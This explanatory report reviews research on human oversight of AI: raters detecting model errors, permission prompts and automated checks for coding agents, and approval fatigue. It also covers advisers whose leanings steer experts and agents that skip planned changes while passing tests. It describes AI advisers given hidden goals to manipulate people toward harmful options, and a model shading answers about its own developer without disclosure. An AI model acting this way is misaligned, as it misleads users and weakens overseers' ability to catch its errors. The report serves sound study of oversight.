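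In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. They gave an initial probability for each answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave a final probability. The researchers told them the model was usually right, and chose the questions so that its own answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers.

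Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. If they had always adopted the model's answer, they would have been right 75% of the time. The published figures also allow a rough calculation of how often participants caught the model's errors.

| | Right when the model was right (576 cases) | Right when the model was wrong (192 cases) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
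| Participants | about 473 | 72 | 71% |
| Always adopting the model's answer | 576 | 0 | 75% |

Participants therefore had a hit rate of about 38% and a false-alarm rate of about 18%, a d′ of only about 0.6. An organisation would still rather rely on these participants than defer completely to the model if accepting a wrong answer harmed it more than about 1.4 times as much as rejecting a right one.

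Even the hit rate of 38% overstates how often participants caught errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation, so there was no error to catch. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself or put together useful information. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions will work less well against a model that is wrong but consistent.

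Reading arguments for both answers did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. It made people more accurate when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. But it made their stated probabilities less accurate overall, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329. The group without the arguments trusted the model more, and the model was usually right. Telling participants about a £6 bonus had no detectable effect.

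The second experiment gave people more time and better resources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web without AI tools. Half of them also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

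People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Domain experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave of 67 participants, people with the list did slightly worse (72% against 74%). That difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer and changed the instructions.

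After searching the web, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, and this also happened in the second wave. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. That is plausible, but participants might also have become more confident because the web contains more misleading evidence on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. To separate the two explanations, researchers could let a random half of participants search before they see the model's answer.

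Ten other people answered the questions using only web searches. They were right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 for people who saw only GPT-4's answer. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two did worse than nearly all of them. Seeing the model's answer may help weak researchers and hold back strong ones, but the group was too small to establish this, and its members were not randomly assigned.

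### A more hopeful result, reanalysed

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to an unreliable language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

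If close questioning had exposed the model's errors, longer conversations would probably have led to better answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people instead answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. If a model is right on 70% of questions and a person knows a random 20% of the answers, this strategy gets 20% + 80% × 70% = 76% right, even though the person never finds a flaw in the model's reasoning. The advantage shrinks as models correctly answer more of the questions that people can answer themselves.

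The reanalysis does not prove this explanation, because harder questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. On a reading-comprehension test, conversation length made no difference, so people may have contributed something else there. Even so, any study of oversight should report the comparison with deference and the hit and false-alarm rates.

### Correcting the ratings

Developers can try to correct biased ratings before training on them. One method adds a reliability term for each rater to the Bradley–Terry formula. In a version that *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes, the probability that rater k prefers A to B is

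σ(αₖ × (r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 1 point more than B, a rater with α = 2 chooses A 88% of the time and a rater with α = 0 chooses at random. A rater with α = −1 chooses A 27% of the time, so the analyst can reverse that rater's choices and still learn from them. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues, 2026) estimates rewards and workers' reliability together in a similar way. As in Dawid and Skene's model, the data alone can't show whether higher scores mean better or worse answers, because reversing the sign of every α and every score gives the same probabilities.

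The method in *PEBS* (2026) adjusts for how each rater uses the scale and pulls noisy estimates towards the group average. Methods like this can find a careless or unusual rater, but not a bias that all raters share, because it becomes part of the scores themselves.

To correct a shared preference for length, a developer can include length in the formula:

probability of preferring A = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b × (length of A − length of B))

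The developer estimates b along with the scores and then trains the language model on r alone. Long answers often contain more useful information, so this correction may also remove credit they deserve. Pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths give a better estimate. If raters choose the longer version 60% of the time, length alone adds 0.41 to its score. The same approach works for confident wording.

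Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward for any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the earlier example, the penalty would be 0.41, and the model would still agree 30% of the time, rather than more often. Applying the penalty requires someone who knows that the belief is false and software that reliably recognises agreement.

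Raters also make mistakes because they can't see everything that matters. Suppose an answer cites a paper that the rater can't open, and 20% of such citations are invented. If a genuine citation is worth 1 point and an invented one is worth −4, an unchecked citation is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 points on average, however convincing it looks. A model that accounts for what the rater could see would give the citation this average value instead of the full point. Building such a model requires knowing how often citations are invented and what raters assume about them. A simpler test is to give the paper to a random half of the raters and compare the two groups' choices.

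### Experts who rule out wrong answers

Some questions span so many specialities that no single person can judge the whole answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking experts only about the part they know. For example, a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the cause is not heart disease.

For a question with K possible answers, the organiser picks one answer at random and asks the relevant expert whether it is correct. If the expert says yes, the right answer is known. If the expert says no, the organiser has ruled out one wrong answer. Let q be the share of these second cases in which the AI avoided the answer that the expert ruled out. The AI's accuracy is then

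accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 90%, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. A wrong AI answer has a one-in-three chance of being the wrong option that the expert happened to check, so an AI that chose that option 10% of the time must be wrong about 30% of the time.

These partial labels carry less information than full answers, so in this example the organiser needs about 3.9 times as many for the same precision. The estimate is also sensitive to experts' mistakes. If 5% of the answers they ruled out were correct, the estimate would fall from 70% to about 61%.

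Yin and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice benchmarks, including financial and medical ones, and used it to improve AI agents. It doesn't extend easily to open-ended writing, where nobody can list all the possible answers and assign an expert to each.

The method was designed to measure an AI's accuracy, but an organisation could also use it to test generalist overseers. When the AI gives an answer that an expert has ruled out, the organisation can check whether the generalist caught the error. Because the expert's option was chosen at random, these errors are a fair sample of the AI's errors on such questions. When an expert has confirmed the AI's answer, the organisation can check whether the generalist wrongly rejected it.

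### Errors and values

Correcting a rater assumes that the rater made a mistake, when a surprising choice may instead reflect what the rater values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never separate the two. Suppose a rater always picks the more confident answer:

- The rater wants accuracy but mistakes confidence for a sign of it.
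- The rater wants confidence and recognises it perfectly.

Both explanations predict the same choices, but only the first gives a developer reason to correct the ratings. A developer who uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry model effectively assumes the second, apart from random noise.

More observations do not solve the problem in general. If the rater switches to the cautious answer after seeing a fact-check, the first explanation looks better, but the rater might instead value confidence except when a fact-check is on the screen. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any set of values can explain any behaviour under suitable assumptions about how the person turns values into choices. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

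The simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can be wrong. One of the simplest is that people want exactly what they do, which takes barely more words than describing the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation also has to specify each bias and how strong it is in each situation. Another explanation, about as simple as the realistic one, is that the person has the opposite values and always chooses what serves those values worst. The claim that the realistic explanation is more complex than the simplest ones rests on an informal argument, not a proof, but it seems right because psychologists have needed long lists of biases to describe human judgment.

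To choose between the explanations, a developer has to add assumptions about what people want or how they reason. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Several are reasonable for raters:

- People want true answers to factual questions. A developer can then plant answers with known errors and measure which styles lead raters to miss them.
- People's choices reflect their values better when they have more relevant information. If raters change their minds after a fact-check, the later choice counts.
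- Some features, such as the name on an answer, should not matter, so any effect of varying them at random is bias.
- The rater has agreed to apply written instructions, so a choice that breaks them is an error whatever the rater personally prefers.

Evidence about how raters reach their decisions can also help. If a rater prefers an answer for its accuracy but never opened its sources, the choice is weak evidence that the answer is accurate. Interpreting how raters decide still depends on assumptions like those above.

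These assumptions support correcting raters on facts much more strongly than on tone, politics or how blunt advice should be. Suppose 70% of raters prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones, and both groups know what they want. The formula with reliability terms could give the minority a negative α. It would then count each long answer they chose as evidence that short answers are better, even though their choices were not mistakes.

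Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review research that treats disagreement among annotators as information. In one study, Davani and colleagues found that models that kept annotators' individual perspectives could do better than a majority vote on subjective tasks. *PEBS* also points out that a reward model fitted to the average rater may not match any actual person.

Whether to correct a disagreement also depends on why the developer asked for ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three purposes. Raters may extend the developer's own judgment, in which case the developer can correct those who misapply the instructions. They may provide evidence about some fact, in which case better evidence can show that a rating was wrong. Or they may have the authority to decide how the model should behave. If raters with that authority understand the choice and still disagree with the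 developer, they have not made an error, and changing their ratings would take away the authority the developer gave them.

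## Software developers approving the actions of coding agents

Many coding agents, AI agents that work on software projects, show the developer a permission prompt before an action that might do harm, and the developer allows or refuses it. Mistakes are easier to define in these decisions than when a rater chooses between two answers, because hardly anyone wants an agent to wipe a company's database, for example.

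### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic began replacing most permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, with an automated check. The check is a language model that blocks commands if they look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this check with human approval in an experiment similar to the use of planted threats in baggage screening.

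A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Because they had planted the command, they could score the testers without relying on an automated check. The dangerous command never ran, even when testers approved it. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

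In real use, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but the figure alone is weak evidence, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 1% deserved refusal. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work, so they don't approve everything it shows them. But they may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, so neither rate measures how well they spot danger.

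### What people add to the check

Anthropic ran the automated check on the same commands, and the check blocked 937 of them (89%). The published counts are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. If people and the check had erred independently, people would have caught about 16. The shortfall is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance, though the uncertainty would be greater if many testers saw the same few commands. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people too.

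Adding a human reviewer to the check would have increased the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. This estimate assumes that people would behave the same way with the check in place, but they might become even less careful because they expect it to catch mistakes.

The overlap between people's errors and the check's matters even more when the reviewers are better. Suppose people refused 80% of the dangerous commands overall. If their errors were independent of the check's, 23 of the 1,053 commands would get past both. If they caught 30% of the commands the check missed, 81 would. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that organisations have an additional person review consequential actions. To learn what that person contributes, an organisation should measure the share of the first reviewer's missed errors that the second reviewer catches.

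### Poor judgment or a high threshold

Anthropic does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity or threshold. The table shows how much both depend on that rate.

| Harmless commands refused (assumed) | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.1 |

Testers in the first row can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones fairly well but hardly ever refuse anything. Those in the last row can't tell them apart, or don't read them. Asking people to be more suspicious might help the first group but wouldn't help the last. The fall from 17% to 5% could also reflect either problem. Each session included ordinary prompts as well, and the share of those that testers refused would largely show which problem it was.

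Each tester saw only one planted command, which is far too little to rank individuals, and so the early and late refusal rates come from different people. Testers who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, and they might have approved the command whenever it appeared. Unless the researchers randomized when each tester saw it, some of the decline may reflect differences between the early and late testers rather than fatigue.

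The testers also had no files of their own to lose. Developers might read more carefully when their own work is at risk, or less carefully when they are busy and nobody is evaluating them.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and its check may work best on plainly dangerous commands. In an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic concedes in the same article that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison finds the evidence of fatigue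 convincing, but he also points to the 11% of commands that the check let through and asks for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

### A model as the judge of real sessions

Anthropic's second comparison used real work sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged, but it relied on an AI model to judge them. The model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

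The grader may share the check's weaknesses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in its earlier test, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A grader that made the same mistake would record the action as requested by the user and leave it out of the 2.4%, which would make the check look safer than it is.

Selection also weakens the comparison between modes, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier projects. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they would differ if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other. A better comparison would assign the modes at random and have people who don't know the mode grade a random sample of all sessions. The planted commands are much stronger evidence that people miss danger.

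### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people stop paying attention to what they approve because they get too many requests. It can set in within one session, unlike the loss of skill that may follow months of working with AI.

Many developers turn off some or all permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of the active users of its command-line version have written rules that let some commands run without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not made the effect of the command clear. The reports only cover cases in which something went wrong, so they don't show how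 risky it is to let actions run automatically or to approve unclear prompts.

Many developers say they approve coding agents' actions without checking them closely. Of 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. Among careful code reviewers the figure was 61%, so an organisation can't assume that developers who review code thoroughly also check an agent's commands.

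Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more, but the difference remained when Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. All of these answers are self-reports, which can be inaccurate. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a controlled study by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), 36 people who checked a coding agent's work often missed planted defects that produced no visible failure, but remained highly confident.

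*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on change over months. The study followed 400 people reviewing agents' proposed changes to public software projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects, so a general increase in leniency does not explain the rise.

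Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains why approvals rose and comments fell, but they did not measure code quality. The agents may instead have improved, which would raise approvals and leave reviewers less to comment on. Showing reviewers the same faulty change at a randomly chosen point, early or late, would separate the two explanations.

### Asking less often

One remedy is to send people fewer prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds, in a model of a reviewer who tires, that asking about every action can be less safe than asking about some. Anthropic's figures make this plausible. Someone who refuses 17% of dangerous commands during the first 50 prompts and 5% during the next 50 stops about 11% over the whole session. Suppose a filter passes on only the ten most suspicious commands, and these include 89% of the dangerous ones. A fresh reviewer would then stop 0.89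 × 17%, or about 15%. That is better than 11%, but blocking all ten commands outright would stop 89%. The filter's benefit is largely lost if an inattentive person can approve the commands it flags, although people might look harder at a command if they knew why it was flagged.

In one experiment, fewer approval prompts did not lead to better decisions. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those 7. When a model let 8 routine actions through and people had to decide only on the other 10, they blocked 53.9%.

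A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, mainly because they set 81% of their rules to "ask me" and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Recruitment for this group continued after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. The sessions were also too short to produce much fatigue. Not every approval was a mistake. Most people, for example, were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight, although nobody had requested it.

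Developers often have little choice in how a coding agent's actions are approved. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the usual alternative to constant approval prompts in commercial agents is a model that reviews the agent's actions, and users may have little control over it.

### Showing more, from a source other than the agent

Approval prompts may also fail because they show too little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the most common prompt, a raw command on a single line, is also the least informative. A request to send a file to an auditor looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the user allowed the agent to share only summary totals and that the file contains every invoice.

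*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, who each judged six harmless and six unsafe requests. The most detailed prompts used information from a monitor that records what the agent did and never relies on the agent's own account. Because the study also reports refusals of harmless requests, readers can calculate d′ (sensitivity) and c (response bias).

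| What the prompt showed | Unsafe refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 23 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 33 s |

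With more information, people became better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones and more willing to refuse. Most of the gain came from the added facts. Spelling out the combined effect may have helped further. Its estimated benefit over the plain log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 3.8-point loss to a 19.7-point benefit.

Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, a much higher share than in normal work. If 10 of 10,000 requests were unsafe and people refused at the same rates as in the study, switching from the shortest prompt to the fullest would lead them to refuse about 3 more unsafe actions and about 580 more harmless ones. It would also increase reading time from 27 to 55 minutes per 100 prompts. Detailed prompts therefore make sense mainly for the few actions that could do serious damage.

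The reviewer also comes to depend on the monitor, which detected 89% of violations in a separate test. Any violation it misses never appears in the summary. Keeping the monitor independent of the agent still seems worthwhile. Anthropic's automated check was worse at catching actions that users had not authorised when it could read the agent's own messages and the output of its tools.

### Reviewing plans

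A developer can instead approve a plan once, before the agent starts. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people take plans more seriously than single commands, but they don't always read them closely. Of the ten practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), six skimmed or rushed through plans, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand.

The researchers then built a tool that sets out a plan's assumptions, decisions and tests, and lets developers comment on each. Sixteen developers used both this tool and an ordinary plan mode. With the new tool they made 20 requests for tests or other evidence, compared with 6 in plan mode, and corrected or added required behaviour 15 times, compared with 7. Review and revision took 18.0 minutes on average, compared with 8.2. The developers became more willing to let the agent carry out the plan, but they did not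 score significantly better on a short quiz about it.

More confidence without better judgment would make oversight worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a new display of an agent's work. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Felder and colleagues planted no faults in their plans, so their study can't show whether the extra ten minutes helped anyone catch one.

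Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. When agents carried out the plans without supervision, they fulfilled 31 of the 33 checkable requests that developers had added with the new tool, and 11 of the 18 added with the ordinary mode. One program passed all the researchers' tests of the required behaviour even though the agent had left out the planned changes to the web and mobile versions.

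## Professionals whose AI adviser was given a leaning by the experimenter

When one option is clearly wrong, such as running a command that would wipe a company's database, an experimenter can plant that error and see whether a developer catches it. This test doesn't work for an analyst choosing between two sound statistical methods, because neither is wrong. The experimenter can still measure how strongly an AI adviser influences the analyst's choice by randomly assigning which method the adviser favours.

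Suppose an adviser recommends method A to a random half of 100 analysts and method B to the rest. If 80% of the first half choose A and only 30% of the second half do, the recommendation changed the share choosing A by 50 percentage points. The analysts' own reasons for liking A can't explain a gap that large, because the recommendations were assigned at random. Calculating the gap doesn't require knowing which method is right. The gap is also more informative than how often people agree with an AI, since someone who agrees 80% of the time may be following it or may have reached the same conclusions independently.

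### A coin flip for each decision

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, used this method to study expert judgment. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had, spent about an hour working with Anthropic's agent Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. According to the Chinese technology site 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), about 40% of the cooperative's farms had joined the service, and the board would extend it only if it raised productivity by about 3–4%, but had not defined productivity.

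The participants had to make four analytical choices and then a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare how much enrolled farms changed with how much the others changed | Compare the two groups directly and adjust for their differences |
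| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | All members |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

Both options are defensible in each row, but they can lead to different advice. For example, if the service raised harvests by 5% and costs by 3%, yield per hectare would rise by 5% and yield per unit of cost by about 2%. Only the increase in yield per hectare would meet the board's threshold.

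A separate coin flip for each participant and decision determined which option the agent would favour. The German site KIberblick reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) that hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for its side, never to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. No participant guessed that somebody had assigned the agent's position.

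### How far the choices moved

On the four analytical choices, participants matched the agent's leaning 86% of the time. This figure overstates the agent's influence, because someone who ignored the agent would still match a leaning set by coin flip half the time. The difference between the two groups was 72 points. If the leaning determined 72% of the choices and participants made the other 28% on their own, half of that 28% would match by chance, giving 72% + 14% = 86%.

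The researchers had registered four effects to estimate.

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's leaning | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Option chosen on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |

According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registering late left some room to fit the plan to early results, but hardly enough to produce a gap of 72 points.

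The direct effect on the recommendation is uncertain, since a p-value of 0.069 implies a 95% interval from about zero to 35 points. But the agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier choices, which determined the estimate that participants compared with the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the four assigned leanings alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. With at most 50 recommendations, the 82% has a standard error of at least 5 points. An overseer who examines only the final recommendation could therefore miss most of the agent's influence on it.

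The third effect would be the clearest evidence of error if a larger study confirmed it, because an analyst who estimates a gain well below the threshold and still recommends a rollout has contradicted their own analysis. An auditor can see this without knowing how well the service worked.

Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent contradicted them and, given the 53-point difference, about 7% of the time when it agreed. But in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its view before participants had stated theirs. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Some of the 72 points may therefore come from people letting the agent proceed with its suggestion rather than from persuasion. Researchers could separate the two by having the agent recommend one option but carry out both analyses, so that choosing the other option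 requires no extra work.

*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026), another Chinese account, reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. But a study of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference. All of them had passed a test of causal inference, which narrowed the range of skill. They were also new to farming, and an agricultural economist might have had firmer views about how to measure productivity.

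### Fewer serious mistakes with the agent

Eleven other analysts did the task without AI. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. These percentages correspond to about 6 of 11 analyses and 3 of 50, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The analysts without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65.

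The agent may still not be the cause. According to 新智元, the 11 analysts chose to work without AI. If so, they may have differed from the others in skill or working habits, and only random assignment would make the comparison fair. But it's plausible that a capable agent prevents coding mistakes. An organisation that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence might get analyses that are more independent but contain more errors.

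### Whether deferral between two good options is an error

Nobody can say that an analyst who measured yield per hectare should have measured yield per unit of cost instead. If the two options are equally good, accepting the agent's suggestion saves time without reducing accuracy. The study therefore shows that analysts deferred to the agent, but it doesn't show automation bias, which would require evidence that they checked the suggestion too little.

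Deferring to the agent can still mislead people who rely on the analyst's recommendation. A board that asks for an expert's recommendation usually assumes that the expert considered how to define productivity. If the agent chose the definition and the analyst accepted it without discussion, the board has received the agent's judgment presented as the analyst's.

The consequences are larger when many analysts use the same agent. KIberblick reports that an agent without an assigned leaning chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts who work alone may disagree about how to measure productivity, and readers can see from the scatter in their results that the answer depends on the method. If a shared agent steers them all to one definition, their results share a bias but vary less, so they look more certain.

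The size of the problem depends on how strongly the agent's defaults influence people. Suppose a shared leaning settles each analyst's choice 72% of the time, as in the experiment. Two analysts' choices would then have a correlation of about 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.52. By the formula used earlier for panels of AI judges, ten analysts would be equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.52), or about 1.8, independent ones. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary work, because the experimenters told the agent to argue for one side, and an agent without such instructions might push its preferences less.

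AI systems also have leanings that no experimenter gave them. *Value Leakage* describes a test in which a user considering an investment in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst. Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agent in the analysts' experiment, gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and mostly did not disclose this influence. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed the same medical evidence differently depending on whether the researchers labelled the exposure as a vaccine, as alcohol or as "exposure X". An analyst who follows such an agent adopts its leaning and can't detect it from a single analysis.

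### What people report about the influence

After the task, 52% of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. In their written justifications, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick also found that those who had always followed the agent's leaning were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

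The evidence doesn't support calling this classic subconscious manipulation, as Alex Imas of Google DeepMind does in a quote published by 新智元. The agent argued openly, and participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. People asked to justify a method normally give reasons for it rather than say who first suggested it, so leaving the agent out isn't the same as denying its influence. The 52% also concerns the final recommendation, on which the agent's direct influence was smallest. The figures do show that an organisation can't estimate deferral from written justifications, because a reader could not tell an adopted argument from an original one.

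An older experiment with estate agents, described in The Transmitter, provides stronger evidence of denial. Researchers gave them property listings with manipulated prices, which swayed the agents as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted the price had influenced them, but most of the estate agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgment.

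People's general attitudes to AI are not a much better guide. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists think aloud as they worked with a coding agent. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the work. Those who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but independent ratings of their work were no higher. With 20 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest relationship between trust and quality.

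### When one of the options is wrong

Ma and colleagues' task did contain an error to catch. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, but the data did not record who had left, as the instructions noted. Left to itself, the agent tended to invent a label for "likely to leave" from some of the employees' characteristics and then predict that label from the same characteristics. Its accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless, because the model was only recovering a rule the agent had written.

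Of the 20 notebooks participants submitted, 15 presented a trained model, and 11 of those contained this circular reasoning. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, while novices more often left the main decisions to the agent. People who left more to the agent got further with the task, but their solutions were more often invalid.

Expertise seemed to help in this study, although it had no reliable effect on the analysts who evaluated the farming service. The difference may be because experts are good at noticing faults, and a defensible option that the agent favours has none. The studies also differ in who took part. Ma and colleagues deliberately recruited people with very different levels of skill in data science, which makes an effect of expertise easier to see. They describe their results as a source of hypotheses, and the short time limit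 may have exaggerated the conflict between checking the work and finishing it.

An experimenter can also make the adviser favour an option designed to be worse. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI advisers. One tried to help, one had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and one had the same hidden goal plus a list of psychological tactics. Participants made three hypothetical decisions, which were either financial, such as buying a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as handling a fight with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to the adviser.

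*The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), an article on the site Nonalgorithmic, adds details from the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in September 2026. The conversations lasted at least ten turns, and the advisers had each participant's personality profile. The hidden goal was a score that gave the adviser 100 points for moving the user to the target option, 50 for another bad option and 0 for the best one.

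| Decisions and adviser | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option | Called the adviser helpful | Mentioned a possible hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial, hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial, hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional, neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
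| Emotional, hidden goal | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional, hidden goal and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

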